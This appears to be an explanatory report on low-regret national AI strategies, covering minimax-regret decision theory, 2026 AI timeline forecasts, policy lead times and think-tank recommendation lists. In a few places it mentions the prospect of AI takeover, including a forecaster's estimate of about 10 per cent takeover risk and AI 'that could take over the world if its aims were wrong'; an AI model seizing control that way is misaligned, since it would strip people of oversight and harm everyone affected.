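# Low-regret national strategies for AI competitiveness, and how to argue for them across governments

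## What is a low-regret national AI strategy?

A low-regret national AI strategy is a plan for keeping or improving a country's position in artificial intelligence that adds little danger and would look sensible in hindsight whether very capable AI arrived within a couple of years, took decades or never came. Such a strategy is useful to governments because they commit money and pass laws now, while researchers disagree about how fast the technology will develop, and because some of what they pay for (power lines, data centres, trained staff) takes years to be ready.

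Policy organisations have put forward such plans under at least three labels. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, compares six model strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI, proves unlikely. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, lists "robust" options, which its evaluators expect to perform well in each of five imagined futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway take-off. The labels overlap but don't mean the same thing, so a finance ministry has good reason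 to ask which one applies to the plan it is paying for.

A country's competitive position is its standing relative to others in AI capability, adoption and supply chains, and in the income and power these bring. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and the armed forces, and a country can do well at it without building frontier models. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI. A middle power, here, is any advanced or large economy other than the United States and China, such as Japan, Germany or India. A timeline is an estimate of when AI with transformative effects will arrive. A policy's lead time is the time between the decision and its effect.

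People often confuse two costs in this debate. The safety cost of a competitive measure is the extra danger it creates. If a government presses its companies to release models sooner and they cut testing to comply, the added risk of accidents or misuse is a safety cost. The safety tax is what a country gives up in money, speed or performance to make its AI safer, such as the weeks a developer spends on those tests. Fist and colleagues describe a safety tax when they warn that, without an international agreement, regulating American companies could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. A strategy can have a low safety tax and a high safety cost, so a government that tracks only one will misjudge it.

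### "No regrets" in climate policy

The vocabulary of "low-regret" strategy comes largely from climate policy. On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the new American secretary of state, told the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that the world probably could not wait for every uncertainty about global warming to be resolved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, he added that the first steps should be justified on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the standard example, since it would cut carbon dioxide and also reduce dependence on foreign oil. The All Our Yesterdays blog post *Jan 30, 1989* attaches the "no regrets" label to this speech, though the phrase doesn't appear in the newspaper's report and Baker may not have used it. At the same meeting Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, said that efficiency was critically important but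 would not be enough by itself, and that harder decisions about fossil fuels lay ahead.

Gray and Rivkin (1991), *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*, used the phrase to name the administration's position. When negotiations over a climate treaty began that year, European governments wanted binding targets and timetables. The United States, as *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* recounts, rejected them and proposed programmes that were useful in their own right. So "no regrets" gave cautious governments a reason to act but go no further. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the free-market think tank CEI, later stretched the label to cover removing government interventions in the market, as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits.

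IPCC's *No Regrets Options* defines a no-regrets option as a way of cutting emissions with a negative net cost, meaning that its side benefits exceed what it costs, without counting any climate damage it avoids. Such an option would pay for itself even if warming turned out to be harmless. The same text mentions a broader meaning, under which a no-regrets policy must also not prevent a country from choosing a better option later, but notes that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted it. It adds that costing studies used the term in different ways, and that most left out some of the external and implementation costs. IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeats this criticism, so a fair number of the measures that analysts listed as free may have had a net cost.

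If an economy already uses its resources efficiently, no improvement is free, and every cut in emissions reduces output. Studies that start from individual technologies usually assume some inefficiency and find free options, while studies that start from the whole economy assume efficiency and find none. The IPCC explains that the disagreement is about whether the economy is efficient to begin with. The same reasoning applies to AI. Anyone who offers a government a costless measure is claiming that a market or an institution currently gets something wrong, and should be able to name the failure.

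The climate definition also compares a measure with doing nothing, while decision theory uses a stricter standard, the best available alternative. A training programme that returns slightly more than it costs in every future is no-regrets in the climate sense, but decision theory would still count regret if the same money could have achieved far more elsewhere.

### Regret and the minimax rule

The statistician Leonard Savage brought regret into decision theory in 1951. Write V(a, s) for the payoff of option a if future s arrives. The regret of a in that future is

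R(a, s) = [the largest V(b, s) among all available options b] − V(a, s).

Regret is therefore zero for the option that turns out best and positive for the rest. Strictly, a no-regret policy has zero regret in every future. Almost no policy achieves this, and many policy papers use "no-regret" loosely to mean low-regret. A low-regret policy has small regret in every future the government takes seriously.

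Minimax regret turns this into a rule. The government finds each option's largest regret across the futures, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes the result as the choice uniformly nearest to optimal. The rule needs no probabilities, which is much of its appeal when experts can't agree on any. Britain's National Grid runs the calculation every year, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which network reinforcements to start (Anderson and Zachary, 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*).

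In this example, a government has three options, and transformative AI may come in 2, 8 or 25 years. The payoffs are made-up points of national benefit, minus spending and any added danger. Regrets are in brackets.

| Option | AI in 2 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 25 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the frontier | 50 (0) | 20 (15) | −30 (70) | 70 |
| Wait | −60 (110) | 0 (35) | 40 (0) | 110 |
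| Build capacity and adoption | 30 (20) | 35 (0) | 30 (10) | 20 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same column. If AI arrives in 2 years, racing scores 50 and waiting scores −60, so a government that waited has a regret of 110. Building capacity is the best option only in the middle future, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, and it is the minimax regret choice. It also scores above zero in every future, so it would pass the climate test as well.

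A different rule, maximin, which Savage called "ultrapessimistic", picks the option whose worst payoff is least bad. It gives the same answer here, but it can go wrong where minimax regret does not. Suppose analysts add a future in which AI ends in disaster whatever the government does, with payoffs of −999 for waiting and −1,000 for the other two options. Maximin now recommends waiting because its worst payoff is one point better. Regret in the disaster future is never more than 1, so adding that future doesn't change the minimax regret recommendation. A main argument Anderson and Zachary give for regret is that it puts weight on the futures where the decision makes a difference.

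### How an unchosen option changes the answer

Now an adviser proposes a fourth option, an emergency national programme with a payoff of 150 if AI comes in 2 years, 0 if it comes in 8, and −100 if it comes in 25. The payoffs of the first three options stay the same.

| Option | AI in 2 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 25 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the frontier | 50 (100) | 20 (15) | −30 (70) | 100 |
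| Wait | −60 (210) | 0 (35) | 40 (0) | 210 |
| Build capacity and adoption | 30 (120) | 35 (0) | 30 (10) | 120 |
| Emergency programme | 150 (0) | 0 (35) | −100 (140) | 140 |

The emergency programme is not chosen, but it raises the best payoff in the first column from 50 to 150. Every other option therefore looks worse in that column, and capacity-building now looks worse than the race. The choice switches to the race, even though nobody has learned anything new about the race or capacity-building.

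The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an option nobody wants should not decide between the others, and he considered it very serious. Anderson and Zachary prove that for any option that is strictly the best in at least one future, someone can design an additional option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. In the invented example, even waiting becomes that choice if the emergency programme is replaced with a scheme worth 200 in the 25-year future and −150 in the other two. The largest regrets are then 160 for waiting, 170 for capacity, 230 for the race and 200 for the scheme. Anderson and Zachary point out that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. A ministry that drafts the list of options for its own cabinet is in much the same position.

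The flipped result is also odd because, with four options on the table, no set of probabilities makes the race the best choice on average. The race matches capacity-building only if the probability of AI in 2 years is at least the sum of three-quarters of the probability of the 8-year future and three times the probability of the 25-year future. At any such odds, the emergency programme does better than either. Suppose a government chooses by averages and, after giving the 2-year future some probability, splits the rest evenly between the other two. It would build capacity if that probability were below about 41 per cent and launch the emergency programme if it were higher. Anderson and Zachary construct a case of the same kind to counter the common belief that minimax rules amount to giving every scenario equal weight.

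Not everyone thinks this disqualifies the rule. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that an axiom such as Chernoff's cannot be used to judge a decision rule without considering the context. Manski asks how much the violation reduces welfare, and observes that when the rule gives a single answer, no other available option is at least as good in every future and better in some. That is true of the race, but it is a fairly weak guarantee. If payoffs scale with effort, a government that put a quarter of its effort into the emergency programme and the rest into capacity would score 60, about 26 and −2.5 in the three futures, beating the race in each. The rule could not select this mixture because it was not among the listed options.

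The choice of futures affects the result just as much. Without the 2-year column, capacity-building wins again, with or without the emergency programme, and its largest regret is only 10. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners adjust one continuous quantity, such as the size of a compute budget, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer under fairly general conditions, however many the analysts wrote down. Planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore get an answer that depends on two equally arbitrary scenarios.

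A policy is low-regret relative to a list of possible futures and a list of options, so readers learn little from the claim that a measure is low-regret until they have seen both lists. Whether the emergency programme belongs on the list of options depends on whether the government could carry it out, which can't be determined from the regret calculations.

A low-regret strategy need not be a moderate one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from the climate literature, derived candidate policies from them and ranked the candidates by their largest regret. As the title reports, the robust choice was to cut emissions faster. Whether a moderate AI policy has the lowest regret likewise depends on the payoffs.

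### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a looser method, developed at RAND, that takes account of some of these problems. It is meant for situations of "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. AI policy arguably meets all three conditions. The method keeps Savage's definition of regret but doesn't choose a strategy by a single number. A robust strategy, in this method, has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the parties' different values, even if it isn't the best in any of those futures.

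Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, and propose a strategy. The computer then searches for futures in which that strategy fails badly. The analysts either revise the strategy and repeat the search, or decide that they can live with the failure and say so openly. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because the method is most vulnerable when the set of scenarios is too narrow. They also report Savage's own doubts about his rule, including that people in a group can manipulate it by misreporting how much weight they give to each future, and that it can put too much emphasis on unlikely disasters.

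When they tried the method on global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. Robust strategies usually adapt. For example, a firm might try a new product in a test market, then expand or withdraw depending on sales. The test market has option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an American AI strategy based on option value. Under this strategy, the United States would put avoiding disaster and keeping its options open first, and would try neither to win the race to human-level AI nor to slow it. A smaller example is funding research now on verification, which means technical or intelligence methods for checking that another party keeps an AI agreement. The government would then have the tools if an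 agreement became urgent, and would lose only a modest research budget if none were ever made.

Robustness is not the right aim for everyone. Lempert and colleagues note that leaders dissatisfied with their country's position may care most about the few futures that offer a huge gain, and see a missed chance as the real failure. A government that believes it has fallen behind in AI could reason this way and see 30 points in every future as managed decline.

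### Where countries stand in late 2026

How far behind a country is depends on what one measures. At the frontier, the contest is between the United States and China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do, so even Washington depends on them for information. Governments have responded in part by creating national AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom. Chinese developers are also interested in kinds of progress outside the contest with the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this interest both to the constraints they face and to Beijing's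 priorities.

The European Union is the best-documented case among the rest. In data from November 2026, EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) expresses the EU's level on each measure as a percentage of the American one:

| Measure | EU level (United States = 100) |
|---|---|
| People using generative AI | 109 |
| Businesses using AI | 101 |
| AI research publications | 79 |
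| Data-centre capacity | 31 |
| Large-scale AI models | 9 |
| AI chips per person | 5 |
| Private AI investment, relative to GDP | 5 |

Europe has roughly kept up on diffusion but lags in compute, capital and frontier models. Private AI investment in 2025 was $21 billion in Europe and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University figures cited by 陈 (2026) in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, a Chinese press article on the EU's first leaders' meeting about AI competitiveness. Other middle powers have different strengths, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, and that they can preserve some freedom of choice by acting together.

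At the end of November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The EU's main plan for compute is a €30 billion project to build seven very large AI data centres, or "gigafactories". According to 陈, most of the project is still at the proposal and site-selection stage, and in late October officials extended the deadline for national bids for the second time.

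## How does uncertainty about timelines change what a government should do now?

Delays to projects such as Europe's gigafactories do more harm the sooner very capable AI arrives, and forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the middle of the century. A government has to choose its projects before forecasters agree, knowing that some will finish too late.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

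AI forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different events. Some forecasters predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Others predict when superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Some predict when AI will take over the work of AI research, because they expect superintelligence to follow soon afterwards.

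Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives one of the earliest dates for superintelligence. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is perhaps a one in three chance of it arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking for himself and not for the board.

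The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, abruptly changed its forecast this autumn. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that by the end of 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the large change in the forecast rested mainly on a fairly imprecise estimate.

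Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has a slightly longer timeline. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, he now expects AGI within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the estimate to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can speed up its own development very far without more chips and data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such a runaway process within three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The slowest forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked the experts when most of the panel would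 agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives LEAP's demanding definition of AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel answered in April and May, before most of this year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

### How well past forecasts did

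The recent forecasting record is a reason for a finance ministry not to dismiss the early dates as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 would have done well.

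The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

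The most aggressive forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress, though not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd's figure is 70 to 90 per cent.

This record is a good reason to move expected dates for AI capabilities earlier. It is weaker evidence about when economies will change, because Todd's scores mostly concern test results and company revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A country whose competitive position depends on adopting AI may therefore have more time than one trying to build the best model.

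### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should spread probability over many years instead of asking whether timelines are short or long, because well-informed people disagree and no one can say which of them is right. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. By transformative he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

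Individual forecasters are often just as uncertain, though people who quote them tend to leave the uncertainty out. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. A minister who hears only "2030" will probably plan for 2029 to 2031, even though Kokotajlo thinks it more likely that such AI will arrive outside those years.

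Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to plan around the most convenient date on the grounds that experts consider it credible. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events have begun. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, because new evidence moved its forecast by about a year. But that shift took less than three months, and hardly any public project can be started and finished with that little warning.

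### Setting lead times against arrival dates

A security clearance for one new official in the United States takes 6 to 18 months. Permits for a European data centre can take more than 48 months, and a new American transmission line takes about ten years. Let F(L) be the probability that transformative AI arrives within L years. A policy with a lead time of L years then takes effect beforehand with probability

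P(in time) = 1 − F(L).

The table applies this to the two forecasts in Ord's essay. It interpolates linearly between the points each man gave and rounds the results to the nearest 5 per cent. The two men's definitions differ somewhat. Kokotajlo now expects earlier dates, so his column is probably too generous.

| Project | Lead time | In time on Ord's forecast | In time on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
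| Security clearance | 18 months | 95% | 85% |
| European data-centre permits | 4 years | 85% | 50% |
| US transmission line | 10 years | 60% | 25% |

The chance that a project delivers benefits before transformative AI falls with every year of delay, but a slow project can still be the better choice if it achieves enough. Suppose a government can afford either the transmission line or a programme that takes 18 months, and counts only benefits that begin before transformative AI. On Ord's forecast, the line is the better choice if it would do more than about 1.6 times as much good as the programme (95 divided by 60). On Kokotajlo's, it would have to do more than about 3.4 times as much.

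Ord makes the same calculation about writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real influence. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so he guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

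The calculation undervalues projects that are still useful if they finish late. A transmission line that opens a year after transformative AI arrives can still carry electricity, and there will probably be buyers for all of it. A scheme for testing models before release loses much more of its value if it is late. The calculation also overvalues projects that need several steps, because lead times add up. A data centre that has its permits still needs a grid connection, a building and chips.

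Governments can also shorten lead times. If the European permits took one year instead of four, their chance of arriving in time would rise from 50 to 90 per cent under Kokotajlo's forecast, and from 85 to about 97 per cent under Ord's. Faster permitting is most valuable to people who expect AI soon, but it doesn't hurt those who expect it later, as long as officials still do the same checks.

### Spreading the bets

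Ord advises planning as a portfolio, with different people and organisations preparing for different arrival dates. The mix matters more than whether any one project suits every date. He would weight the portfolio towards early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks most governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may focus on it too much and neglect work that needs five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

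He also points out that late arrival would mean arrival in a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. American controls on chip exports might have backfired by then, by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. A country that designs its policies around today's companies and governments is therefore betting on early arrival, even if it doesn't intend to.

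Ord is writing mainly for people who work on AI risk, but the approach suits a national budget better than a single career, because a government can fund a two-year project and a ten-year project at once. However, some projects undermine each other. A country can't build trust with a rival for a treaty in 2035 while running a secret crash programme to beat it by 2028.

### Eight possible worlds

Dates are only part of the uncertainty. In January 2026 Foreign Affairs published an essay by Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, available in full as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three binary questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period with uneven abilities, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating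 on adoption because it expects to be able to imitate later. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, compared with CFG's five futures for Europe.

Four of the eight contain superintelligence, and American policy looks quite different in each:

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to copy** | Consider an emergency programme like the Manhattan Project; enforce the tightest possible export controls; talk to China about loss of control | Skip the emergency programme; guard models and staff; give allies access; use the lead to slow down for safety |
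| **Easy to copy** | Stay at the frontier, but concentrate on defences against cyber and biological attack; don't rely on one national champion | Consider holding back, while watching for a secret race; invest in robotics; spread American systems abroad |

Without superintelligence, a narrow lead in AI is no longer decisive, and putting AI to use matters more than expensive attempts at a breakthrough. If China is racing and AI advances are hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman expect a long contest in research, robotics and manufacturing, with steady investment instead of emergency spending.

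A few priorities make sense in most of the worlds: chips and the energy to run them, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing, allies, and managing the risks of accidents and misuse. An emergency programme is worth considering in only one. Export controls would help in some worlds but not others. Sullivan and Feldman think they would be nearly useless if China had built its own supply of advanced chips, but would still delay its progress if it were catching up by stealing or imitating models.

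The essay doesn't treat its eight worlds as equally likely. It advises policymakers to choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous alternatives, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's foreign affairs project. This is close to RAND's robust decision making, but with far fewer scenarios.

The scheme's main gap is that it leaves out when superintelligence arrives. It puts arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2045 in the same world, yet a power line that takes ten years to build would help only in the second case. A government would have to add arrival dates before it could use the scheme to plan infrastructure. A middle power would also need to replace the scheme's question about China, perhaps with whether the leading countries will keep selling it access to their models.

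### Preparing for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders seldom get to choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Officials could see the trends in advance but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form they might take. Chorev and Predd want Washington to do that planning for AI now, because an AI crisis could come this decade or even this presidential term. Their argument doesn't depend on short timelines, and they address it to both optimists and pessimists about AI. They expect some measures that look unnecessary today to seem obvious in hindsight.

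Sceptics reply that planning around the worst case distorts priorities. Money and officials' attention are limited, so a government that treats a 10 per cent possibility as its main scenario will neglect the other 90 per cent. Savage had a similar worry about minimax regret. Sullivan and Feldman warn that if a strategy is built on one set of assumptions about AI and those assumptions are wrong, it will waste resources and the United States could lose its lead.

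The reply is a strong argument against acting as if the worst will happen, but a much weaker one against preparing for it. A crisis exercise, a list of emergency powers or a draft agreement costs little if nobody ever needs it, while a crash programme is expensive. Erdil's view that it is too early to pause AI development is a useful check here. Yet Patel reports that he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, even though one puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent and the other above 50.

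### Which policies depend on the date

Lead times and the eight worlds together suggest a rough sorting.

| When the policy pays | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At any date | Faster permits; better security at AI laboratories; officials who understand AI; wider use of existing AI | Benefits start within a few years and don't require transformative AI |
| Only if AI comes soon | An emergency national programme; rules written around today's leading companies | The cost is high, or the policy goes out of date |
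| Only if AI comes late | A domestic chip industry built from nothing; a new research field | Little of use exists for many years |

Better laboratory security is an example of a measure in the first group. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks that fixing security would take at least several months and possibly a year, and he wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they have done so. He fears that if they later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their work and race ahead. Even someone who expects no superintelligence has a reason to stop competitors from stealing research that cost billions.

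Which group a policy belongs to can depend on its design. A transmission line that also serves homes and factories is useful on any timeline, but the value of one sized entirely for AI data centres in 2036 depends on what the industry looks like by then.

Governments can start the first group now. For the other two, they should usually start with a small first stage, such as creating the legal powers for an emergency programme without the programme itself, or funding a few dozen doctoral places before a whole institute. The first stage has to include whatever takes longest. For example, a government that waits for a clear warning before it hires its emergency team may then spend up to 18 months getting the team cleared to read the evidence.

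## Which policies do the published low-regret lists recommend, and how were they chosen?

CFG, the Institute for Progress and RAND have all proposed measures that a government can start now. They used different tests to choose them, so a measure that one of them calls robust might fail another's test.

### Scoring options against five futures

CFG began with a longlist of more than forty interventions. Many came from a report on Europe's position in a world with AGI (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), which RAND Europe and CFG published together, and others came from CFG's own scenario work and academic literature. Seven CFG staff members then evaluated each option separately. They rated its urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, described how it would perform in each of five futures, and stated their overall confidence in it. Each also picked a personal top ten.

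CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. Six are meant to build Europe's competitiveness, for example by unifying its capital markets or speeding up permits for data centres. Seven defend its digital sovereignty, for example with AI-powered cyber defence and secure data centres for government work. The other seven are meant to give it influence over global rules, and include funding for safety research and a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory with enough compute to train large models.

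Here is how two of the twenty came out:

| Future | What happens | AI expertise in government | Tax-base reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and existing AI spreads widely | Valuable, with lower stakes | Less urgent |
| Big AI | A few companies control the best systems | Important | Important |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete and neglect safety | Essential | Important |
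| Diplomacy | An accident or strong evidence of danger brings governments together | Vital | Useful |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates its own development | Essential | Critical |

CFG's proposal on expertise is for governments to hire technical specialists at close to industry pay, skip the usual months of recruitment and put them in units with real authority. It scored 3 for urgency, 2 for tractability and 3 for difficulty. The case for it hardly depends on how fast AI improves, because officials need to understand AI whether they are buying it for hospitals or negotiating a treaty about it. CFG cites as a warning a 500-page report on AI by a Dutch government advisory council, which took three and a half years to write and doesn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The main drawback is that the best candidates often come from the companies the government regulates,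 so CFG wants conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods.

The value of tax reform depends much more on how AI develops. European governments often tax wages considerably more heavily than company profits. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, income would move from wages to profits, and tax revenue could fall even in a growing economy, while more people would need support. And when a European call centre replaces its staff with voice agents from an American company, some of the taxable income leaves Europe. If AI progress plateaus, little of this happens. The option scored 2 for urgency, 1 for tractability and 3 for difficulty, and CFG concedes that there seems to be no easy solution. Higher corporate taxes may drive companies away, and taxes on AI would slow its adoption.

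CFG asks finance ministries to develop plans for the reform, and the option is low-regret only because it stops there. If progress stalls, an unused plan will only have taken some officials' time. An AI tax already in force would be much worse, because CFG expects countries in a plateau to compete mainly on how well they use AI. Enacting the reform would therefore be a bet on large-scale automation.

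Tax reform also looks like an option that CFG's procedure for disputed cases should have flagged. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial when at least three of the seven evaluators saw serious downsides in particular futures, or noted that its value depended heavily on which future occurred. A flag was a warning and didn't remove an option from the list. But CFG doesn't name the options it flagged, and none of its twenty robustness notes describes a future in which the option does harm.

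The threshold of three can also hide a well-founded objection. Suppose each of the seven evaluators has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a real flaw in an option. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 per cent, but the chance that three or more do is only about 35 per cent. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but regret is about the futures in which a policy goes badly wrong, and only one evaluator may have spotted such a future.

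### Testing measures against conditions

The Institute for Progress published its American list, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards such automation, but were unsure how much it would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They still favoured some preparation, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

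Because of these doubts, Fist and colleagues set five conditions for any measure. It should:

1. apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
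5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

They identified 23 measures in seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. In the Institute for Progress's wording, the last measure is for countries with national AI institutes to collaborate on risk guidelines and on verification.

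Only the third of the five conditions is about regret in different futures, and it considers just one future, in which automated research doesn't arrive. A measure can meet this condition either by being cheap or by having clear benefits, so an expensive measure can pass without anyone comparing its benefits with its cost. Fist and colleagues argue for their measures in prose and don't score them, so readers have to apply the test themselves.

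The cybersecurity programme does well as a low-regret policy because criminals and spies already exploit software flaws, so fixing them is useful even without further progress in AI. One part, Operation Patchlight, would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free compute for three years, so that they can repair weaknesses in open-source software before attackers exploit them. Another, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source software into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws. The programme should also help AI diffusion. Fist and colleagues suggest that if important software had been secure at the start of 2026, the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable model might not have prompted the American government to restrict its deployment.

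Part of the programme would have internet, cloud and financial companies pool data about their networks to track AI-driven attacks, possibly with help from the National Security Agency. Such a system could be misused for surveillance. The fifth condition doesn't address this risk because it covers only regulators.

The programme's other problem is timing. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2026, Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. That left about four months to prepare, and most of that time has passed. A three-year programme can only help against later models, which will be much stronger. Fist and colleagues say AI's cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months, a rate that would increase them about 150-fold in three years. Defenders would have better tools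 too, but could use them only as fast as they could test and install repairs.

The biological programme qualifies as low-regret for a different reason. Its defences would also work against natural pandemics, so it meets the third condition whether or not AI helps novices make biological weapons. It isn't clear that AI does help them. Fist and colleagues report that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, although models have kept improving on biology tests since then. The group wants $80 million a year for an early-warning system that sequences genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics. It also wants reserves of respirators, factories ready to make countermeasures quickly, and a law requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their customers and orders.

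Fist and colleagues argue for starting early on the grounds that attackers mostly need knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure, which take much longer to build. The early-warning system is cheap by federal standards. The stockpiles, the factories and the proposed incentives for cleaning the air in buildings probably aren't, so they are low-regret only if their benefits justify the expense. Screening could also delay legitimate research, though Fist and colleagues want to keep that burden small.

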